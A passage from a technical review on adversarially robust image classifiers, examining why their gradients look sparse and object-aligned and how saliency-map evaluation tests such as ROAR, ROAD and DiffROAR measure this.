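The Hoyer measure is 0 if all derivatives in the gradient have the same absolute value and 1 if only one differs from zero. Thresholded sparsity is the share of derivatives whose absolute value is below a fixed threshold. Halving every derivative leaves the Hoyer measure and the Gini index unchanged but can greatly raise thresholded sparsity. Since robust training shrinks the whole gradient, a rise in thresholded sparsity alone doesn't show that the map is more concentrated.

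For comparison, pure Gaussian noise has a Gini index of about 0.41 and, for a CIFAR-10 image, a Hoyer value of about 0.21. None of the measures depends on where the pixels are, so a map that follows an object would keep the same score if its pixels were shuffled into random dots.

The Hoyer measure and the Gini index can disagree. A map with 100 derivatives of size 1 and 2,972 of size 0.05 has a Hoyer value of 0.58, far above that of noise, but a Gini index of 0.37, slightly below noise's. On screen, the map would look like 100 bright dots on black. Yet the faint values make up 60% of the total, so an ℓ∞ attack would get more than half its effect from pixels that look black.

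### From linear models to networks

Lunk and colleagues extended the theory to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled 0 and 1. They replaced the adversarial loss with the ordinary average loss R(f) plus a penalty on how far an attack can push the output f(x) in the wrong direction:

$$R(f)+\mathbb{E}\begin{cases}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} f(x+\delta)-f(x) & \text{if } y=0\\[2pt] f(x)-\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} f(x+\delta) & \text{if } y=1\end{cases}$$

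If the loss is |f(x) − y| and outputs stay between 0 and 1, the ordinary loss plus the penalty is exactly the adversarial loss. For an image with label 0, for example, the ordinary loss is f(x), and adding the penalty gives the highest output the attack can reach. For other losses, the two objectives are only loosely equivalent. The penalty divided by ε is called a nonlocal total variation because it measures how much f varies within a distance ε of the data. As ε shrinks, it approaches the average of the gradient's dual norm, which is ‖∇f(x)‖₁ for ℓ∞ attacks.

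Their objective also includes weight decay, a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The theorem concerns what happens as the numbers of data points and neurons grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero at the same rate. Some subsequence of the best networks then converges to a classifier with the lowest possible average loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

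where α is the limit of λ/ε, and [f]_B measures how large the weights of a very wide network must be to represent f. Adversarial training with a tiny budget would thus act as a tie-breaker between equally good classifiers. For a linear model, the expression becomes ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. In the two-pixel regression example, (1, 0) is the best choice up to α = 1, and with stronger weight decay the second pixel gets some weight too.

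The theorem proves that the average ℓ1 norm is small, but not that individual maps are sparse. Lunk and colleagues infer sparsity from the known effect of ℓ1 penalties. Their two-dimensional illustration shows why this inference can fail. In a central unit square, both labels are equally likely at every point, so the data do not determine the boundary there. After ℓ∞ training, parts of the boundary ran parallel to the axes, so the gradient there had only one nonzero component. After ℓ2 training, the boundary was roughly diagonal.

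If the points are spread evenly, though, the ℓ1 penalty is the same for both shapes. A boundary that follows two sides of the square has length 2 and a gradient direction with ℓ1 norm 1, so its penalty is 2. The diagonal has length 1.41 and a gradient direction with ℓ1 norm 1.41, so its penalty is also 2. The ℓ2 penalty is lower for the diagonal, at 1.41 against 2. In this case, then, the ℓ1 penalty is no higher for sparse gradients than for dense ones, but it does not select for them.

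There is also a gap between the theorem and practice. Lunk and colleagues note that no comparable framework exists for ordinary deep networks, and that the proof requires weight decay proportional to ε. The budget ε also must not shrink too fast as the number of images n grows, so (log n)^{3/2}/(ε√n) has to approach zero. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, this ratio is still about 5.

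### What happened in deep networks

The experiments by Lunk and colleagues are therefore important evidence in their own right. They trained an 18-layer network (ResNet18) on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ budgets, five random seeds per budget, and fixed weight decay. As the budget grew, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient fell, while thresholded and Hoyer sparsity rose. Even budgets that barely changed accuracy had a clear effect. Existing ResNet50 models for ImageNet, which has far larger images, showed the same trends. In the robust ImageNet model they examined in detail, most derivatives were extremely small, but very few were exactly zero.

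In a test closer to the theorem, they trained two-layer networks to tell frogs from ships. The Hoyer value was about 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay. It was 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the total-variation penalty. The increase is clear, but it only reaches about the level of Gaussian noise, so "sparse" here means sparser than after standard training.

The most informative comparison used ResNet18 with other kinds of training. Weight decay alone barely changed the Hoyer value. Adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks lowered the gradient's ℓ1 norm, but the Hoyer value did not rise, and it fell slightly at larger budgets. Smaller gradients are therefore not necessarily sparser, and the type of attack matters, as the dual-norm argument predicts. The result also limits what sparsity can explain, because the skin-lesion networks and many of the image-drawing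 classifiers were trained with ℓ2 attacks and their gradients still showed recognisable structure.

The structure also appears in gradients for classes that are not in the image. For a photograph of a hummingbird, Lunk and colleagues computed the gradients of the "goldfish" and "tennis ball" logits. The robust models' maps were again sparser and more structured than the standard model's. A clean map for a class is therefore not evidence that the model detected that class in the image.

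The attack used in training shapes the gradient, so a designer can choose the attack to get a particular kind of map. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) replaces the fixed budget with a cost h(δ) that grows with the perturbation. To first order, the attack then maximises δ·g − h(δ), and the maximum value, the Fenchel conjugate of h, acts as a penalty on g. If the cost is ‖δ‖₂²/(4λ), for example, the penalty is λ‖g‖₂², which Ross and Doshi-Velez used. Sparsity is in this sense partly a design choice, because other costs would favour other patterns.

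### When the evidence is spread over many pixels

A short explanation is useful if each input means something by itself. A doctor, for example, can check three blood values more easily than thirty. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) reports that, in models of the risk of death from sepsis, an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient left fewer relevant variables for each patient and made the explanations agree better with clinical knowledge. It also notes that pixels are not individually meaningful, so this advantage doesn't carry over to images. Bhusal and colleagues observe that robust models' maps sometimes leave out structurally relevant regions.

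A map can also be sparse because the model doesn't use good evidence. Suppose that each of an image's 3,072 values is on average 0.01 above mid-grey in one class and 0.01 below it in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. A single value predicts the class barely better than chance, but the average of all the values almost always predicts it correctly, because averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.0018. A standard model could use all the values equally, and its uniform grey map would be correct, like that of the day-or-night classifier.

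An ℓ∞ attack of 4/255, or about 0.016, can push every value past mid-grey and reverse the answer. Suppose one more pixel differs from mid-grey by 0.3 in each class, with the same noise. That pixel alone gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, and the attack barely affects it. A robust model would therefore rely on it and ignore the rest, and its saliency map would be a single bright dot. The dot correctly shows what the robust model uses, but the other pixels also contain evidence about the class.

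The weights do not always concentrate on a few pixels. If all pixels are equally strong, as in the image (1, 1), the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same ℓ1 norm, and averaging over noise favours the second pair. But in the image (1, 0.99), minimising the ℓ1 norm puts all the weight on the first pixel, even though the second is almost as informative.

Whether a feature survives ℓ∞ adversarial training depends on how strongly each of its pixels differs between the classes, not on how informative the pixels are together. In the harbour photographs, a high-contrast date stamp could therefore survive more easily than the faint texture of a hull, even though only the hull is part of the boat.

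## Why do the gradients of robust models follow the objects in an image?

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, by Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, offers the best-developed explanation. It proposes that robust training mainly removes sensitivity to changes that make a photograph unrealistic, so the remaining gradient points towards other realistic images. Sparsity does not explain why a robust model's map looks like the object, since networks trained against ℓ2 attacks have recognisable gradients that are no sparser than usual.

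### Realistic images as a surface

An image with 3,072 values is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all points in this space look like television static. Realistic images occupy a thin, curved part of it, called the data manifold, much as a crumpled sheet of paper occupies a thin part of a room. From any point on the sheet, you can move in two independent directions without leaving it, and the plane containing these directions is the tangent space at that point. For a photograph of a boat, a small step within the tangent space might shift the hull or darken the sky, while a step at right angles to it might add faint static.

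Suppose images have only two pixels, which are equally bright in every realistic image. The manifold is then the diagonal line of points (t, t). The table shows the gradients of three linear models that all output t for the image (t, t). Each gradient splits into a part along the diagonal and a part at right angles to it.

| Gradient | On-manifold part | Off-manifold part | Off-manifold share of squared length |
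|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.50 |
| (3, −2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (2.5, −2.5) | 0.96 |

The models agree on every realistic image, so testing on ordinary data cannot distinguish them, but their saliency maps differ. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, credit Anders and colleagues (2020) with showing that changing a classifier off the manifold can manipulate its gradient maps in this way.

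Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju define two properties of a model f at an image x. Let u be Gaussian noise, u_off its off-manifold part, and P the projection onto the tangent space. The model is off-manifold robust to degree ρ if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u)-f(x)]^2}\le\rho$$

and its gradient is on-manifold to degree ρ if

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x)-P\,\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\le\rho$$

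The two fractions become equal as the noise shrinks to zero. When the noise u is small, it changes the output by about ∇f·u. The mean square of this change is σ²‖∇f‖², because the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction. Off-manifold noise changes the output only through the off-manifold part of the gradient, so its mean square effect is σ²‖∇f − P∇f‖². Dividing this by σ²‖∇f‖² cancels σ² and leaves the second fraction.

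The theorem is therefore close to a restatement. It does not show that robust models have either property. When the noise is stronger, the curvature of the manifold and of the model also matters.

### What the gradient of an ideal classifier contains

An on-manifold gradient could still highlight the background, since a photograph with a darker sky is just as realistic. To explain why the maps follow objects, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju divide each image into a distractor, whose pixel values are statistically independent of the class, and a signal, the smallest set of pixels that can be removed to leave only a distractor. In bird photographs whose backgrounds are unrelated to the species, the signal is the bird.

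They then consider the Bayes optimal classifier, which computes the exact class probabilities from the true distribution of images. (This distribution is zero off the manifold, so they use a slightly noisy version that is defined everywhere.) Bayes' rule gives its gradient for class i:

$$\nabla\log p(i\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid i)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j)$$

The vector ∇log p(x | i), called the score of class i, points in the direction that most quickly makes the image more typical of that class. If every class has the same score d on the distractor pixels, the formula gives an ideal gradient of d − d = 0 there, because the probabilities add up to one.

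The definition requires only that a distractor be independent of the class, but the proof needs a stronger condition. Suppose one pixel records the object plus the lighting, and another records only the lighting. The lighting pixel is independent of the class, so it is a distractor. But the ideal classifier subtracts it from the other pixel to cancel the lighting, so the classifier's gradient with respect to the lighting pixel is not zero. The theorem holds if the distractor adds no information about the class once the signal is known.

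The signal can also include things other than the object. In the harbour photographs, the date stamp predicts the class, so it is part of the signal, and a gradient that highlights it would be consistent with the theorem.

### From the ideal classifier to robust ones

To connect this to trained networks, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju propose two hypotheses. The first is that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold, which is formed by the signal parts of images. The second is that robust models are off-manifold robust with respect to the signal manifold. The researchers support the second hypothesis with experiments but do not prove it rigorously.

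The hypothesis is surprising because penalties on sensitivity treat all directions alike. The main argument for it is that the rest of the training objective treats them differently. The squared length of the gradient is the sum of the squared lengths of its on-manifold and off-manifold parts. A network needs some on-manifold gradient to tell the classes apart, but the penalty can remove the off-manifold part without reducing accuracy on realistic images. In the two-pixel example, the penalty is lowest for (0.5, 0.5). For linear models this is a known theorem, since a penalty on squared weights confines the weights to combinations of the training images.

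The argument depends on the ℓ2 norm. ℓ∞ attacks penalise the ℓ1 norm, which is 1 for both (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), so they do not favour the on-manifold gradient over (1, 0), although they do rule out (3, −2). Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju trained their own networks with ℓ2 attacks, ℓ2 penalties or Gaussian noise, so it is unclear how well their account covers ℓ∞ training.

### Alignment rises, then falls

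Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju estimated the tangent space for CIFAR-10 by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short code (here 128 numbers) and reconstructs the image from it. The directions in which the reconstruction changes as the code varies give a 128-dimensional tangent space. They added random noise of a fixed size, either within this space or at right angles to it, and measured how much the output of an 18-layer network changed.

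To measure perceptual alignment, they compared gradients with the score from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. The score is about (D(x, σ) − x)/σ², where D(x, σ) is the diffusion model's denoised version of an image x with noise level σ. They measured the similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two pictures produce in an older network, AlexNet.

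As they strengthened the robust training, the networks passed through three regimes:

- **Weak robustness.** The networks are accurate but respond more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise, and their gradients look noisy.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** The response to off-manifold noise has dropped below the response to on-manifold noise, which has hardly changed. Alignment peaks here.
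- **Excessive robustness.** The response to on-manifold noise falls too. Accuracy drops steeply and the gradients become less aligned again.

The pattern was much the same for gradient penalties, noise-based training and adversarial training. Alignment also rose and then fell on a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The tests on full-size ImageNet used existing robust models, and there alignment only rose. The fall matches what Margeloiu and colleagues saw by eye in their skin-lesion networks, whose maps became noisy again at large budgets. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) gives some independent support for the rise. In attacks that try to reconstruct training images from a classifier, the gradients of more robust models generally had more recognisable structure.

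However, the measurements give only limited support to the off-manifold explanation. The estimated tangent space excludes 2,944 dimensions. If a network responds equally to weak on-manifold and off-manifold noise of the same length, the off-manifold part still makes up about 96% of its gradient's squared length. For that share to fall to half, on-manifold noise would have to change the output almost five times as much as off-manifold noise. A network can therefore be more robust off the manifold than on it by this test and still have a mostly off-manifold gradient.

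An autoencoder that compresses 3,072 numbers to 128 must also discard most fine detail. Its tangent directions are probably smooth, coarse changes, so the test may partly measure whether robust networks ignore fine detail.

The diffusion model's score is also an imperfect stand-in, as Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju acknowledge. The theorem concerns the score of one class minus the average over all classes, and this subtraction cancels the distractor. The score by itself describes the whole image, including the background. A gradient that resembles it may lie on the data manifold, but the resemblance does not show that the gradient isolates the signal.

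Their only test of the signal account used images in which they knew which part was the signal. They placed a letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit, a variation on a dataset by Shah and colleagues. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. This supports the account, but only for a letter that never changes shape.

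The division into signal and distractor does not help in many tasks. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju note that an ordinary MNIST digit has no distractor, and that a large collection of varied classes, where even the background is related to the class, may not have one either. ImageNet, the source of many of the most striking robust-gradient maps, is probably such a collection. If the whole image is signal, the theorem does not predict that the gradient will concentrate on the object.

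Brightening a whole photograph slightly gives another realistic photograph, so the day-or-night classifier's uniform grey gradient can lie on the manifold. All of the image is signal, yet the map shows no object. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found adversarial examples on the manifold itself. These are realistic images that fool the classifier, so a gradient can also point towards realistic changes without pointing towards the features that people use.

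### Predictions do not fix the logit map

An older account is that a clean gradient describes what images look like, rather than how the network tells classes apart. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from a property of the softmax. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of (2, 1) and (12, 11) both give 73% and 27%. The number can be any function g(x) of the image:

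$$\frac{e^{z_i+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \nabla(z_i+g)=\nabla z_i+\nabla g$$

Adding the same function g of the input image to every logit changes each logit's gradient by ∇g without changing the model's predictions. If g is a large multiple of the top-left pixel's brightness, the saliency map for every class becomes a bright dot in that corner.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19, a 19-layer ImageNet network. They summed the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten and added the result to every logit. GradCAM maps computed from the logits moved to the top-left corner, whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog, but maps computed from the probabilities did not change.

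If the labels do not determine the logit's gradient, something else must give it structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest reading each logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density, so that exp(z_i(x)) measures how plausible x is as an image of class i. Applying Bayes' rule to these densities gives the softmax, and the gradient of a logit is then the class score implied by the network. They hypothesise that the gradients look meaningful to the extent that this implied density resembles the real one.

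They tested this on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, by adding a score-matching term to the training loss. For a logit z_i, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 z_i(x)+\tfrac12\|\nabla z_i(x)\|^2\Big]$$

Minimising this term favours logits that peak at real images and have gentle slopes there. A contrasting version, called anti-score-matching, maximised the first part of the term, the curvature, up to a limit. The researchers then produced images by following each network's gradient from random inputs, and a separate classifier labelled them.

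| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated images classified as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The gradient maps followed the same broad pattern, being noisiest after anti-score-matching and most aligned after score matching or a gradient penalty. In a deletion test, Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the lowest-scoring pixels and recorded the accuracy. The maps of the score-matched and penalised networks were the best at finding pixels that the standard network did not need, ahead of even that network's own maps. This fits the idea that such maps contain information about the images as well as about the particular network.

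However, the experiments do not separate the effect of modeling the density from the effect of smoother gradients. Score matching includes a gradient penalty, and the plain penalty did better in the table without trying to model the density. Anti-score-matching rewards sharp curvature, which would make the gradients rougher under any theory. The ranking is also uncertain, because when Srinivas and Fleuret varied the settings for score matching, the share of generated images classified as intended ranged from 41% to 86% among networks with more than 70% accuracy.

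The logit shift also affects the evidence for the off-manifold account. In their main CIFAR-10 comparison, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju compared the sum of all ten classes' logit gradients with the score from a diffusion model that didn't use class labels. But subtracting the average logit from every logit would make that sum zero everywhere without changing the predictions. The comparison therefore measured a part of the gradient that has no effect on the predictions. They found the same pattern with the gradient of a single class and a class-specific diffusion model, but the gradient of one logit also includes the part shared by all the logits.

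### Gradients taken after the softmax

The shift argument does not reach gradients of the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work through the algebra. The gradient of the probability p_c is

$$\nabla p_c=p_c\Big(\nabla z_c-\sum_i p_i\,\nabla z_i\Big)$$

Adding g to every logit leaves the bracket unchanged, because ∇g is added in the first term and subtracted in the second. The bracket has the same form as the gradient of the ideal classifier, so it would have been more suitable to compare with the theorem. The loss gradients that Tsipras and colleagues pictured are the negative of the bracket for the correct class, so a shift shared by all logits cannot explain the difference they saw between standard and robust models.

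Like loss gradients, though, probability gradients nearly vanish when the network is confident and right. With two classes and a probability of 0.999, the gradient of the probability is about a thousandth of the gradient of the gap between the two logits. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random fluctuations can then dominate. The gradient of the logit gap avoids this problem because the gap does not saturate. It is also unaffected by a shift shared by both logits, which cancels in the difference.

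Even so, predictions do not fully determine these gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding ripples like those in x + 0.1 sin(50x) to the loss would change its gradient greatly. The models (1, 0) and (3, −2) also have identical outputs on the manifold but different gradients off it.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) argues that the gradients of robust classifiers resist arbitrary manipulation because the attack used in training depends on them. This is partly right. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.1 lowers the output of the (3, −2) model by 0.36 and that of the (0.5, 0.5) model by only 0.07, so robust training does discourage large off-manifold gradients. But adding the same function g to every logit of a robust model can still change its saliency map completely. The attack follows the loss gradient, which this shift does not alter, so robust accuracy stays exactly the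 same.

A clean logit map therefore depends partly on how networks are ordinarily built and trained, not only on their robustness. The off-manifold part of a gradient can also be useful. Mackey and colleagues studied a method that uses average derivatives to read concepts from the inner layers of language models. Keeping only the on-manifold part made the readings substantially worse. They could also alter a model's off-manifold behaviour to erase concepts from the readings without changing the model's outputs.

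### Does training for aligned gradients give robustness?

Training for alignment does produce robustness, as Ganz and colleagues found, even without any perturbed images in the training. They added a term to the usual loss L_CE that compares the gradient for each class t with a target g(x, t):

$$L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\sum_t\Big[1-\cos\angle\big(\nabla z_t(x),\,g(x,t)\big)\Big]$$

The simplest targets point from the image x to a representative r of the class, so g = r − x. The representative could be an arbitrary training image from the class, the average image of the class, or the image in the class most similar to x. A more principled target is the diffusion model score for class t minus the score for images in general. By Bayes' rule, this difference estimates the gradient of log p(t | x). Anything common to all classes cancels, so the difference is a better stand-in for the ideal gradient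 than the class score alone.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer network, with budgets of 0.5 for the ℓ2 attacks and 8/255 for the ℓ∞ attacks.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Target: one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Target: diffusion scores | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
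| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

The gain in robustness is large, but the one-image target gives reason to doubt that perceptual alignment fully explains it. The vector r − x is the gradient of −½‖x − r‖², a very smooth function that measures how close x is to the template r. A network trained to match this gradient has gradients that change slowly from image to image, which could make it robust whether or not a person finds the template meaningful. Diffusion scores improved robustness further, which suggests that the content of the target also matters. Increasing λ improved both alignment and robustness, but it also enforces smoothness more strictly.

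Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, 2024) note that the method of Ganz and colleagues helped only slightly on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset. They used a simpler method on full ImageNet, penalising the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on unaltered images. Under ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255, their transformer reached 51.6% accuracy, against 56.1% for adversarial training. The penalty depended on smooth activation functions. In a 50-layer convolutional network with ReLUs, it reduced accuracy on unaltered images and barely improved robustness.

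They also trained networks to concentrate their gradients on the image's edges, without penalizing the gradient's size, and this too made the networks significantly more robust. An edge map is the same for every class, so the gain in robustness cannot require alignment with class-specific features. Interpretable models also don't have to be robust. *Towards White Box Deep Learning* (2024) reports a counterexample, although it concerns models designed to be interpretable, not models with aligned gradients.

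### The shape of robust models beyond the photographs

The off-manifold account describes small steps away from real images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, asked what a network accepts in the rest of image space. For each class, they studied the set of all images to which the network gives a probability above 90%. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability was high enough. They then estimated the number of dimensions from the variances λ_j of the samples along their principal directions:

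$$d=\frac{(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The value d equals the number of directions if all have the same variance, and 1 if only one direction varies. For real CIFAR-10 images of one class, d was about 10. For a standard network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Across 18 networks, d fell as robustness rose, but even the most robust networks averaged about 250.

Part of this relationship comes from the procedure. A fragile network becomes confident after only a tiny change to noise, so the samples remain almost pure noise, which varies in nearly all 3,072 directions. The appearance of the samples is more informative. For a network with 43% accuracy under attack, the samples were unrecognisable in every class. For one with 71%, people could recognise a deer, a dog and a horse, which came from classes with only 80 to 140 dimensions.

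Santurkar and colleagues obtained recognisable pictures more easily, but they started from blurry images with the statistics of real photographs. A robust model's gradient can therefore follow objects near real images and still lead to unrecognisable images when the search starts far from them. This makes a good-looking map of a photograph limited evidence of how the model behaves on unusual inputs.

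Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, offer a rival explanation for cases where the training data are too sparse to trace out a manifold. They proved that, under limits on the size of the gradients and offsets, the classifier with the lowest training loss has a gradient at each training image that is a multiple of that image. This classifier is also as robust as possible near those images. The reason resembles the linear result of Etmann and colleagues. With the offset's contribution limited, the boundary is furthest from an image when the gradient is parallel to that image.

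In their experiments, a handwritten-digit network's gradients resembled the images less when its training data was more heavily augmented, while the gradients of robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks resembled the images more when the networks had greater capacity. The two explanations can overlap, since dimming a photograph usually gives another realistic photograph, which makes the image itself one of the on-manifold directions. But they have different consequences for saliency maps. If a network reached the ideal that Walker and colleagues describe, its logit gradients for "boat" and "dog" would be multiples of the same photograph, and the two saliency maps would be identical after the usual scaling.

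## Do the highlighted pixels matter more to a robust model?

A robust model's gradient can highlight the object in a photograph even if the model's output depends mostly on something else. One way to check is to replace the highlighted pixels and see how the output changes. Tests of this kind differ in what they replace the pixels with and whether they involve training a new network on the altered images, and both choices affect what a good score means.

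### Deletion, insertion and retraining

The deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels from an image, and the insertion test adds them to a blank one. Both tests, also used to compare smoothing methods, track the class probability as the pixels change. A good map gives a small area under the probability curve for deletion and a large one for insertion. Both tests use the original network, but on images unlike any it saw in training.

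Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the information about the class was therefore still there, and the original network had failed mainly because it hadn't been trained on images like these.

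Their own test, ROAR (remove and retrain), avoids this problem by training and testing new networks on images without their highest-scoring pixels. A larger drop in accuracy means a better map. The CIFAR-10 test in which the plain gradient did no better than chance worked the same way. On three large datasets, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels, and no better than an edge filter that does not use the network. SmoothGrad did not help, but averaging the squares of the noisy gradients did far better than chance.

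Retraining has a drawback, which shows up in an artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues used to defend it. Each example had 16 features. Four were related to the label, and a strong random disturbance affected all 16. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 unrelated ones first. Without retraining, removing features reduced accuracy quickly, which made a useless ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held up until all 12 were gone.

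However, the original model did use those 12 features. A least-squares model can use them to estimate the disturbance and subtract it, as the ideal classifier in the previous section used a lighting pixel to correct for lighting. Removing them therefore harms that model, but a new model can learn to make the correction with the other four. The test without retraining correctly identified the features the original model used, and ROAR those that contained information about the label.

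ROAR's results don't settle both questions, though they are often read that way. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a steep fall in accuracy as a sign that the map found the features the model relies on. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the result as more an indicator of the dataset's key features, which fits the example better.

### Clues in the shape of the gaps

Filling the gaps with a single colour causes another problem, because a new network can detect where they are. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object and the test removes it, but the new network can still classify the image from the position of the gap. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

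Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that the effect is large. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which record the positions of the pixels to remove but not their values. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network trained on the full images.

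Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have weight 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If several neighbouring pixels are missing, ROAD solves for all their values together. The filled-in areas are much harder to detect than a fixed colour.

Rong and colleagues then ranked eight saliency methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a fixed colour and retraining, the two rankings were unrelated (rank correlation −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also no longer changed the rankings much, so ROAD skips it and takes less than 1% of the computing time. Because ROAD tests the original network, its results bear more directly on what that network uses. *Spectral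 Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses ROAD for this reason and to avoid the leak through the mask.

Both tests tend to favour smooth maps over grainy ones. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that applying a Gaussian blur to saliency maps improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78, even though blurring a finished map cannot add information about the model. A pixel's neighbours reveal much of its value, so removing the scattered pixels highlighted by a grainy map destroys much less information than removing the solid areas highlighted by a smooth one. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing a random 50% of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, but removing a random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying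 Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own maps improved their ROAR results.

Saliency maps from robust models are often less grainy than those from standard models, and a robust-gradient map could do better on these tests for that reason alone.

### Retraining tests on robust models

Kim, Seo and Jeon applied ROAR to robust models in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019). They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets and made maps from the loss gradient, alone and multiplied by the image. They also used KAR (keep and retrain), which replaces the lowest-scoring pixels, so accuracy should stay high if the map is good. They scored each map by its advantage over a random map.

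The scores rose with the training budget in every case but one, the plain gradient of ℓ2-trained networks under KAR. Accuracy on unaltered images fell as the scores rose. For a given accuracy, ℓ2 training gave better ROAR scores and ℓ∞ training gave better KAR scores. Kim and colleagues concluded that the gradients of ℓ2-trained networks are better at finding important pixels and those of ℓ∞-trained networks are better at finding unimportant ones. But they also describe the ℓ2 gradients as smooth and the ℓ∞ gradients as sparse and discontinuous. Given what Song and colleagues found about blurring, smoothness alone might explain the ROAR advantage of ℓ2 training.

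Kim and colleagues also proposed an early version of the off-manifold account. They attacked networks and used an image generator to measure how far the altered images were from realistic ones. The images stayed closer to realistic ones when the network was robust, and closer still when it had been trained with larger attack budgets. They conjectured that a standard network's decision boundary tilts along directions in which real images hardly vary, and that adversarial training removes the tilt. The attacks in this experiment were large, with a typical change of about 28 of the 255 brightness steps per value on CIFAR-10, so the results are only weak evidence about the gradient at the original image. Shah and colleagues add that the demonstration of the tilt used two-dimensional data, and that the claim is known to fail in higher dimensions.

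Shah and colleagues designed a test for their assumption that pixels with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction. ROAR looks only at the highest-scoring pixels, so they compared these directly with the lowest-scoring ones:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k)=P\big(\text{top }k\%\big)-P\big(\text{bottom }k\%\big)$$

P is the accuracy of a new network with the same architecture as the original. This network is trained and tested on images that keep only the stated share of pixel values, with the rest set to zero. Random scores give an expected DiffROAR of zero. A negative result means the pixels with the smallest gradients are more useful for classification than those with the largest.

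The experiments used fully connected networks with two hidden layers on house numbers (SVHN) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet18 on ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. Each result is an average over five runs.

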